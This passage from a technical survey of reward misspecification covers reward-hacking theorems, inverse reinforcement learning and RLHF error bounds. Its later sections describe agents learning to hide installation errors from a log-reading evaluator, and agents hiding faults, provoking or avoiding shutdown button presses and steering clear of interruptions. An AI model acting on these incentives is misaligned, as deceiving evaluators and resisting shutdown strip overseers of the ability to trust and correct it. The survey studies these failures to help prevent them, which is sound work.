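The same paper therefore introduces a tolerance. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, reality and the model disagree about the order and both differences in value exceed ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for any state and action, measured as total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). With rewards between 0 and 1, the model is not ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

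$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For ε = 1, which is one step's worth of reward, this gives:

| Largest model error δ | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate. The world with the two swapped actions shows that no better formula holds for all models. With an 11-step horizon and a 1% chance of falling into the worthless state, the safe policy is worth 11 and the risky one 10. The model swaps these values, so its value for each policy is off by exactly 1.

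Unexploitability at level ε does not by itself limit the agent's loss to ε, because the model may assign nearly equal values to two policies whose true values differ a lot. However, the proof shows that within the safe horizon the model's value for each policy is off by at most ε, so the policy it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best. The condition on δ, the worst error anywhere, is harder to meet. If a learned model is badly wrong about one rarely tried action, δ is close to 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to about 1 + ε steps. The formula gives very loose bounds for the two models from the random search. It limits their reversals to 8.8 and 8.5, while the actual reversals on the policies the paper compared were 0.66 and 4.35.

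### Does one reversed pair matter?

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is "arguably too strict". It treats a loss of 0.005 the same as a disaster, and it counts pairs of policies that would never arise in training. It is also symmetric, so it counts cases where the proxy undervalues a policy as well as cases where it overvalues one. A complicated policy may have a low proxy value and an enormous true value, but this is no cause for worry, because a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change by accident. They worry more about simple behaviour with a low proxy value and a high true value. An agent may pick up such behaviour early in training, leading the designer to trust the proxy, and then abandon it as optimisation continues.

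If the proxy reward is within η of the true reward for every state and action, the value it gives any policy is off by at most η/(1 − γ). The policy with the highest proxy value is then at most 2η/(1 − γ) worse than the best policy. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is a loss of at most 0.2 when the rewards of a run can add up to 10. Such a proxy is almost certainly hackable, but it would be good enough for most purposes. However, proxies tend to have large errors in a few places, as in the shower with the short-circuited sensor.

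Optimising a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in which optimising hand-built proxy rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that a designer can't safely optimise a learned reward without limit. They recommend using it to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment. This seems to me the right reading of the theorem, which removes one kind of assurance but gives little information about how often hacking occurs.

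### Doing worse than a reference policy

Another approach considers only the policy that optimisation produces and compares it with one the designer already has. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a definition of this kind by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. The definition requires the proxy and true rewards to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy yields a policy with a lower true value than the reference policy.

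Suppose the reference robot divides its time equally among ten rooms with proxy rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The true rewards are the same, except that the room showing 1.0 is worth 0.5 and the room showing 0.5 is worth 1.0. The correlation between proxy and true rewards is about 0.70. A robot that stays in the room showing 1.0 earns a true reward of 0.5 a step, while the reference robot averages 0.55, so this counts as hacking. But a robot that divides its time equally among the five rooms showing 0.6 or more earns 0.7 a step.

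Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound that separates these cases without using the true reward of any particular room. Let z be the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, and let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy. The gain in true reward is then at least

$$\sigma\left(r z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}\right),$$

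where χ² measures how far the policy's visits depart from those of the reference policy. For the five-room robot χ² is 1, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.07. For the robot that stays in one room χ² is 9, and the bound allows a loss of up to 0.21. Laidlaw and his co-authors had already proposed subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy value during training. Liu and colleagues instead maximise the lower bound directly, and in five test environments their policies had better worst-case returns.

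The guarantee covers only policies that stay where the reference policy goes. Elsewhere the proxy and true rewards may differ by any amount, and strong optimisation may lead an agent to those places. The designer also has to know r, which requires some information about the true reward, such as people's ratings of a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

### Features the proxy leaves out

Neither definition explains why optimisation should lead to bad policies. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives one mechanism. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary of its theorem, optimising a proxy that depends on only some of the features in the true reward can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The theorem assumes decreasing marginal utility, meaning each further unit of a feature is worth less, and increasing opportunity cost, meaning each further unit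 takes more away from other features.

A small example shows how these assumptions work together. Let x be the cleanliness of a house and y the condition of its furniture. The owner's true utility is ln x + ln y, and the resource limit is x² + y² ≤ 2. The proxy is x alone.

| Cleanliness x | Furniture y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 |
| 1.32 | 0.5 | −0.41 |
| 1.40 | 0.20 | −1.27 |
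| 1.41 | 0.11 | −1.87 |
| 1.414 | 0.025 | −3.36 |

At first the robot uses spare resources, and the owner benefits. Once these run out, it can clean more only by damaging the furniture. Raising x from 1.40 to 1.41 removes almost half of what is left of y, and as x approaches its maximum, true utility falls without limit.

The loss is unlimited because the utility function is logarithmic. With √x + √y, marginal utility would also decrease, but total utility could never fall below zero. The owner can prevent the damage by adding y to the proxy, or by forbidding the robot to reduce y, in which case the robot stops at the second row. Skalse and colleagues' theorem requires no assumptions about resources or utility, but it shows only that a reversed pair exists. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume more about the world and can therefore say what optimisation leads to.

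### From a loss to a catastrophe

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy object to Laidlaw's definition because a policy may be worse than the reference policy and still be useful, if the reference policy was good. They add that a single reference point provides no scale. For example, a broken vase and a destroyed city both count as worse than before.

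They propose two reference values. The baseline value is what the designer would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what the designer would get from a sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences, formally the one whose probability distribution has the shortest computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

$$V \ \le\ V_{\text{baseline}} - \eta\,(V_{\text{baseline}} - V_{\text{orthogonal}}).$$

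The toy environment is a 48-by-48 grid with one place the designer wants the state to be near and one the designer wants it to avoid, both in random positions. People have already moved the state close to the good place and will keep improving it without the agent. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from later improvement. A sequence unrelated to the designer's wishes is as likely to be near the bad place as the good one, so the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half the value of people's efforts, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

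Marklund and his co-authors admit that nobody would call any path through this grid a catastrophe. They use the game Minecraft to argue that the definition fits the word "catastrophe" better in a rich world, where the simplest distributions produce random blocks or empty air instead of a city. The result depends on the programming language, though they expect it to be the same for all common ones. Another weakness is that V is an average. In a world with the same two reference values, an agent that achieves 9 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth averages 8.1, which is above the baseline.

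The same three researchers had earlier tried to prove that catastrophe is likely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) examines how much information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain, if the proxy rewards only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. In the paper's simplest case, each possible outcome is safe with a small probability q, independently of the others. Only a fraction p of outcomes turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which ones when choosing the proxy, but the agent finds out and brings about the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward.

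If p is one in a thousand, one can picture the outcomes in a thousand groups, of which only one will be attainable. The proxy has to put a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group, because any of them may be the one that counts. For the agent's outcome to be safe with probability v, the proxy must therefore contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right)$$

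bits of information about the true reward. The general theorem has the same form.

Whether this number is prohibitive depends on p and q, which nobody knows for a real system. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, v is one half and p is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. If p is one in a trillion, it is about 500 gigabytes. The bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and ten bits are enough to pick out a safe outcome if one in a thousand is safe. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures because describing a single outcome may take terabytes, but the bound does not depend on the length of that description.

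The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, under which knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about similar outcomes. Wolpert's theorem makes a similar assumption by weighting all worlds equally. An extended version puts outcomes with the same reward into groups, and p becomes the chance that a whole group is attainable. A broad group such as "the power stays on" may be attainable in most worlds, which would make 1/p close to 1. Marklund and colleagues argue that groups are about as hard to attain as single outcomes, but their argument assumes that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are.

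The later paper also abandons a definition like the one in this theorem, which measured catastrophe by what a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. The paper now calls such definitions problematic because they assume non-obvious facts about the environment.

In their model, random behaviour is harmless and only a capable agent causes a catastrophe, so limiting the agent helps. They prove that for any positive amount of information, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation does better than the best policy chosen without information. The theorem requires that such uninformed policies are not all equally good in the true world. The limit penalises departures from those policies, much as Laidlaw's penalty does. The proof shows that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it.

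Everything so far assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) lets it change during training. The method trains a policy on the current proxy, asks a person to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, and learns a correction, mainly by lowering the reward where the proxy was too high. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The paper also proves that a variant has sublinear regret in small finite worlds where the true return is linear in known features. The designer no longer has to foresee every loophole, but the person comparing runs must be able to recognise the bad one.

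## Inferring the reward from human behaviour and judgements

A designer who can't write down a good reward can try to learn one from people. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what a person does. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system for Google Maps that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But every such method assumes something about how people turn their wishes into actions, because behaviour alone gives no information about the reward.

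### Always turning left

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π exactly in every state, so more data can't help.

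Suppose a person always turns left at a fork. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Go left |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | 0 | 1 | Go right |
| Indifferent: goes left whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either |

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always outputs π.

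The rational and anti-rational explanations form an indistinguishable pair, so every helper loses at least 1/2 under one of them. For the general version, Armstrong and Mindermann use Everitt and colleagues' theorem about false reward signals, replacing the faulty sensor with the person's behaviour.

Watching the person in other environments doesn't reveal the reward either. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward the way p treats its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) in every environment, although the two rewards are opposites.

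### Do simple explanations win?

Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to rule out the explanation that a person is anti-rational and always fails to get what they want. That explanation seems contrived, and scientists normally reject contrived explanations in favour of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object.

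They construct three degenerate pairs from the policy itself. One combines the indifferent planner with a reward of 0 everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The last reverses both parts of the greedy pair. All three are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be:

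1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R). A few more instructions make it apply p to R, which gives π. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π.
2. A few instructions are also enough to turn π into any of the degenerate pairs.
3. The complexity of each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits above that of the simplest compatible pair, where c is the length of those extra instructions.

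The same reasoning applies to (−p, −R), which differs from (p, R) only by two minus signs. Even if the true pair (p, R) were the simplest of all, (−p, −R) would be at most c bits more complex.

The proof shows that wrong planner-reward pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not that a learner would prefer them. Even a small difference in complexity matters, because a standard simplicity prior gives each pair a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits. A pair that is 20 bits simpler than another is therefore about a million times more probable. To show that a learner would prefer the wrong pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, that any pair people would consider reasonable is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. They state this only as a conjecture.

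Their main argument for it is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of information about human bias. For example, people offer more for goods after seeing a high number, even an irrelevant one, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must specify how much of each offer comes from bias and how much from preference. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from mistakes, despite a very long search.

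These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If people act by planning for a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour may compute that reward and plan for it. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain the same program plus a few extra instructions, and the reasonable pair would be the simplest. The conjecture is therefore open.

Simplicity is still a poor guide. For example, a person might turn towards the café at every fork except those with a red sign, where they turn away. They may want to reach the café and misread red signs, or they may dislike the streets with red signs. The two explanations are about equally long, but a helper should lead the person down those streets if the first is right and avoid them if the second is. A rule that favours simplicity will select whichever explanation is a few bits shorter, and since both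 predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour can't correct the choice.

### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. If a language uses the string "0" for the true pair and very long names for all other pairs, the true pair is the simplest. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to languages that can express operations such as "apply the planner to the reward" in a few bits. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, and designing a language to favour the true pair would require already knowing which pair is true.

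A simplicity measure could also count running time as well as length. The greedy pair can be slow, because its planner may have to evaluate the reward of every action, running π each time. With ten actions, that takes about ten times as long. A measure that includes the logarithm of the running time would add only about 3 bits for this, although one that includes the time itself could add far more. The indifferent pair runs π only once, so it does well on both measures. The greedy pair can also run π only once if its planner can read the reward's program code and detect this special form.

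Penalising only the complexity of the reward favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and penalising only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex might still admit a pair that is indifferent in half the states and greedy in the others. The result therefore does not depend on one particular definition, though it still relies on the unproven conjecture.

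Evidence about how a person's brain reaches a decision could help identify the reward. In an example from the paper, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite rewards lead to the same action, but a program that calls when the cards look good differs from one that calls when Bob looks confident. To use that difference, an observer has to know which parts of the program, or of Alice's brain, represent the cards and Bob's confidence.

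Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that it can't derive from behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### Assumptions about mistakes

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested which assumptions are enough in practice. They simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident, or easily diverted by a nearby reward, and each type had a version that also made random errors. A neural network had to learn both how a demonstrator planned and the rewards it was planning for.

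Assuming that a demonstrator plans the same way in every grid isn't enough, because the reversed pair also satisfies this assumption. Shah and colleagues therefore also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward in some of the grids. The table shows how much true reward an optimal planner earned when it optimised the inferred rewards, averaged over all demonstrators.

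| How the learner treated the demonstrator's planning | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned it from 7,000 grids with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed random errors, with better actions more likely | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Learned it together with the rewards, without the optimal start | 2.6% |

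The last learner illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem well. The rewards it inferred were almost worthless, yet when the experimenters moved the walls, it predicted the perfect planner's next action 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the learner that started from an optimal planner.

A wrong assumption can be just as bad. The learner that assumed perfect planning recovered 87% of the reward from a perfect planner but only 8.5% from one that made random errors. Flexibility also reduced the reward recovered, since an exact model of the perfect planner recovered 98%. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the results can't show which assumption suits real people.

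*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns the link between behaviour and reward from cases where the reward is known. This works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in the new cases as in the known ones.

Even a correct description of people's mistakes may not be enough to infer their reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider people who divide a reward t steps away by 1 + t, which fits human behaviour better than multiplying it by the usual γ^t. Suppose buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards is 30. In advance, the whole plan seems worthwhile, with a value of −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. Someone who doesn't foresee this buys a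 membership and never uses it, and an observer who assumes rationality might conclude that they enjoy paying for it. Skalse and Abate prove that for people who discount in such ways, behaviour does not in general contain enough information to identify the best policy, even if the observer knows how they discount.

### The same person in a different world

Now suppose the planner is known and well behaved. A common model is a person who takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q is the value of taking action a in state s and λ measures how random the choices are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the policy still leaves one free number per state. For any function v of the state, the reward

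$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the policy π, and v is then the person's value function. The observer sees how much better one action is than another, but not how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the states that follow.

The building with two rooms shows the problem. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, these two people behave identically, choosing at random between staying and crossing at every step:

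| | Left, stay | Left, cross | Right, stay | Right, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second person's reward | 0 | −9 | 1 | 10 |

The second person loses 9 by entering Right, but being in Right is worth 10 more than being in Left, or 9 after discounting, so the loss and the gain cancel.

The two people stop behaving alike when the discount factor changes. An experimenter could lower it to 0.5 by giving the game a 50% chance of ending after each step. The first person still chooses at random. For the second, the advantage of being in Right next step falls to 5, so entering Right is 4 worse than staying in Left, and the person enters only 1.8% of the time.

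Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, identifies its reward up to an added constant if the two environments meet a precise criterion for being different enough. The two rooms with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 meet this criterion. If the agent never acts randomly, its behaviour contains less information about the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the observer choose the environments, and according to Cao and colleagues this identifies rewards that depend only on the state, up to a scale and a constant.

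*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that behaviour can't reveal a person's preferences about variables they can't influence. For example, a person's enjoyment of sunshine adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it doesn't affect which one they choose. This ambiguity is harmless if the agent helping them can't influence the weather either.

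Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still lead to wrong predictions elsewhere. If an observer assumes that staying is worth 0 in both rooms, the formula gives zero reward everywhere. The observer would then predict that the second person enters Right half the time under the new discount factor, when the true figure is 1.8%. But some predictions are the same for every reward that fits. For example, both people would respond identically to an extra payment for staying in Right, as long as the building and the discount factor stayed the same.

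Recent work extends these results to other kinds of evidence. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses observations of the same agent in different groups, because changing its companions changes the effects of its actions. In the best case, three groups are enough to identify each agent's reward up to state-specific shifts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take when its environment changes, given uncertainty about its whole model of the world.

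None of this overcomes Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Observing a person in two environments identifies the reward only if the observer has already assumed a planner, because an anti-rational person with the opposite reward would behave just as a rational person does in both environments.

### Errors where the data are thin

Developers of language models more often learn a reward from judgements than from behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train a policy to maximise the learned reward. A common assumption is that a person prefers output A to output B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's true return minus B's. If people choose A 73% of the time, A's return is about 1 higher than B's. Unlimited comparisons of all possible outputs therefore determine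 the returns up to an additive constant, as Skalse and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

Real data are limited, so the learned reward R̂ has some error. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) asks when a small error on the training data guarantees a good policy. Let D be the distribution of states and actions in the data, and scale true rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Fluri and his co-authors call D safe, for an error ε and a regret L, if every learned reward satisfies

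$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)\big| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ \hat\pi \text{ is optimal for } \hat R \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi) < L.$$

Here regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. If the implication fails, the result is an "error-regret mismatch", where a reward model is accurate on its data but optimising it leads to a bad policy.

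In one of their examples, a chatbot receives a request for bomb-making instructions, and one possible harmful answer has an emoji in place of every space. With some numbers added, it looks like this:

| Answer | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Instructions in plain English | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with emoji | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The average error is only 0.002, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the instructions with emoji, so its regret is 1. A test set from the same distribution would hardly reveal the problem.

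A low enough error does suffice. To rank the emoji answer as high as a refusal, the model would have to overrate it by 1 or make a mistake about refusals that adds even more to its average error. Either way, its average error would be at least 0.001, so any model with a smaller error leads to a refusal. Fluri and colleagues prove that if every state-action pair has positive probability in the data, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. But the ε they can guarantee shrinks as the rarest pair becomes less probable, and reaching it in a large world may require an impractical amount of training.

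For a fixed ε, a distribution is unsafe if some bad policy mostly does things that are rare in the data. Sometimes every distribution is unsafe. Suppose, for example, that there are a thousand styles of harmful answer. However the designer divides up the data, at least one style gets no more than a thousandth of it, so an average error of 0.001 is enough for a learned reward to rank that style as high as a refusal. With a million styles, an error of one in a million is enough.

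Fluri and colleagues also show that, for any finite MDP, a set of linear inequalities determines exactly which data distributions are safe. In the chatbot example, the inequalities require only that each answer's share of the data be greater than ε. In general, though, working them out requires knowing the true reward.

### What a penalty changes

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model before this training. With penalty strength λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

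$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\big(\hat R(a)/\lambda\big).$$

Suppose the reference policy refuses 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives the emoji answer, and the learned rewards are 1 and 2 as before. With λ = 0.1, the trained policy gives the emoji answer 96% of the time. With λ = 1 it does so only 0.3% of the time, so a strong penalty prevents the disaster here.

It doesn't prevent this for every learned reward. With λ = 1, the emoji answer reaches a probability of one half if its learned reward is 7.9, which is an average error of about 0.008 on data from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the answer only one time in a million, the learned reward has to be 14.8, but the average error falls to 0.000015. A smaller average error is therefore enough to produce a rarer bad answer, because the reward required grows only logarithmically as the answer becomes rarer.

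Fluri and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for RLHF, measuring error by how well the reward model predicts people's choices. Data from the reference policy are unsafe if every prompt has some bad answer that the policy is unlikely enough to give. Fluri and colleagues expect language models to meet this condition because these models give most possible responses a tiny probability.

The proof relies on very large learned rewards. If the designer caps the learned reward at 2 and keeps λ at 1, the probability of the emoji answer in the example can't exceed 0.3%. The cap also keeps good answers rare if the reference policy rarely gives them.

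These worst-case results show that a reward model with low error can still be harmful, but not how likely training is to produce one. Fluri and his co-authors accept that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and describe their results as "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They suggest that the mismatch might explain jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), but they don't test this.

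### Judging from the log

The evaluators discussed so far knew what happened in the runs they judged. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only part of each run. The evaluator forms a belief about the full run from these partial observations, and compares runs by their expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these comparisons as if the evaluator had seen the full runs, so it trains the agent to maximise how good its runs look to the evaluator, J_obs, instead of their true value, J.

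In one of their examples, an agent is supposed to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can attempt the second installation normally, skip it, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second installation, the evaluator believes with probability p that it failed and the agent hid the error, and with probability 1 − p that the agent skipped it.

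Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 2, skipping the installation 0, and a visible failure −1. A hidden failure is worth −3, because the user doesn't know anything is wrong.

| Action | True value | Apparent value | Apparent value if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Skip | 0 | −3p | −0.3 |
| Install with errors hidden | −0.5 | 1 − 1.5p | 0.85 |

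Hiding errors is the worst choice, but it looks best to the evaluator when p is below 1/3. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough therefore trains the agent to hide its failures. In simulations of this example, the agent switched to normal installation exactly where Lang and colleagues' theory predicted.

An evaluator who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints no message, and the evaluator suspects that the agent skipped the installation. The agent learns to prove it did the work by printing a long log that the evaluator doesn't want to read.

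Lang and colleagues call the two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification, and prove that they cover all cases of a certain kind. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates a policy's runs, counting only the runs they overrate, and let E⁻ be the same for runs they underrate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}.$$

Suppose observations are deterministic and the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must then be larger than the best policy's. The evaluator either overrates it more than the best policy (deceptive inflation) or underrates it less (overjustification). This can happen even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

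A designer who knows how the evaluator forms beliefs can correct for them and infer the true returns from the feedback, except for a constant and any change that leaves all the evaluator's expectations the same. In the second example, no such change exists, so the designer can recover the returns. In the first, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The feedback determines only an average of the returns in these two cases, so a reward model may give a very high reward to the case where the agent used the command. The agent may then learn to hide errors even though the designer's model of the evaluator is correct.

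Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated cases, two from each example. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. With the correction, the agent found the best policy in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback left the returns ambiguous. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. In practice, a designer would have to know what an evaluator believes about thousands of lines of log, and beliefs differ between evaluators.

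Letting evaluators see everything in some of the runs would be simpler but would take more resources. Asking the agent what it did would also be simpler, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives reason to doubt that the agent would answer truthfully.

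## Agents that accept being shut down

A designer who can't be sure that an agent has the right reward will want to be able to switch it off. The agent may have a reason to resist, since it earns no reward once it is off. Removing that reason is difficult even in models with two or three steps.

### Five requirements and a button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it. As a test case they consider an agent with a shutdown button, and they list five requirements for its utility function:

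1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's utility comes from its normal goal. If they do, the agent gets a fixed payoff c for shutting down and less for anything else.

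Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers press the shutdown button half the time. The agent can hide a fault, which makes a press less likely, or misbehave on purpose, which makes it more likely. Either action lowers the value of normal operation to 9.

| First action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 50% | 5 + 0.5c |
| Hide a fault | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1c |
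| Provoke a press | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9c |

The agent hides the fault if c is below 7.75 and provokes a press if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, for any costly action that makes a press less likely, a low enough c makes the agent prefer it, and for any costly action that makes a press more likely, a high enough c does the same.

Payoffs between the two thresholds are safe in this example, but if the tricks reduce the agent's utility by only 0.01, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.98 and 10.00. The payoff then has to match the value of continuing almost exactly, even as that value changes. If the agent wins a lottery that raises the value of continuing to 1,000, a payoff of 10 gives it a strong incentive to resist shutdown.

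The obvious repair is to adjust the payoff to the agent's situation. In a method called utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, the agent receives a correction after a press that depends on its first action a:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

Here U_N is the utility of the normal goal and U_S the utility of shutting down properly. The correction gives both branches the same utility, so the three actions in the table are now worth 10, 9 and 9, and the agent works normally. It won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

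The agent also won't put any effort into keeping the button working, which violates the fourth requirement. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery and could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. If that takes any effort, the agent won't do it, however dangerous the machines would be after a press, because the correction offsets the utility it would lose from the damage.

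The third requirement fails as well. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If nothing presses the button, the coin landed heads, so the no-press branch is worth 10. The correction raises the value of the press branch to 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues think this problem might be fixed by replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning, in which the agent asks what would happen without a press instead of inferring from the absence of a press that the coin landed heads. They consider the problem with the machinery harder to fix, because the compensation is central to the method.

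These theorems cover particular ways of combining two utility functions, and don't prove that every possible agent must fail. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) drops the third requirement and argues for agents that want to be shut down, so that an agent that escapes human control would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Such an agent might manipulate people into pressing the button, though the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

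### Learners that ignore interruptions

An agent can also learn from experience to avoid the button. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, a robot can earn 0.9 a step by staying or 1 by moving to the second state. There it earns another 1, unless an operator interrupts and forces it to take an action that pays 0. Without interruptions, using both states is worth 2 and staying in the first is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, using both states is worth at most 1.75. A robot that maximises the reward it actually gets will therefore stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it.

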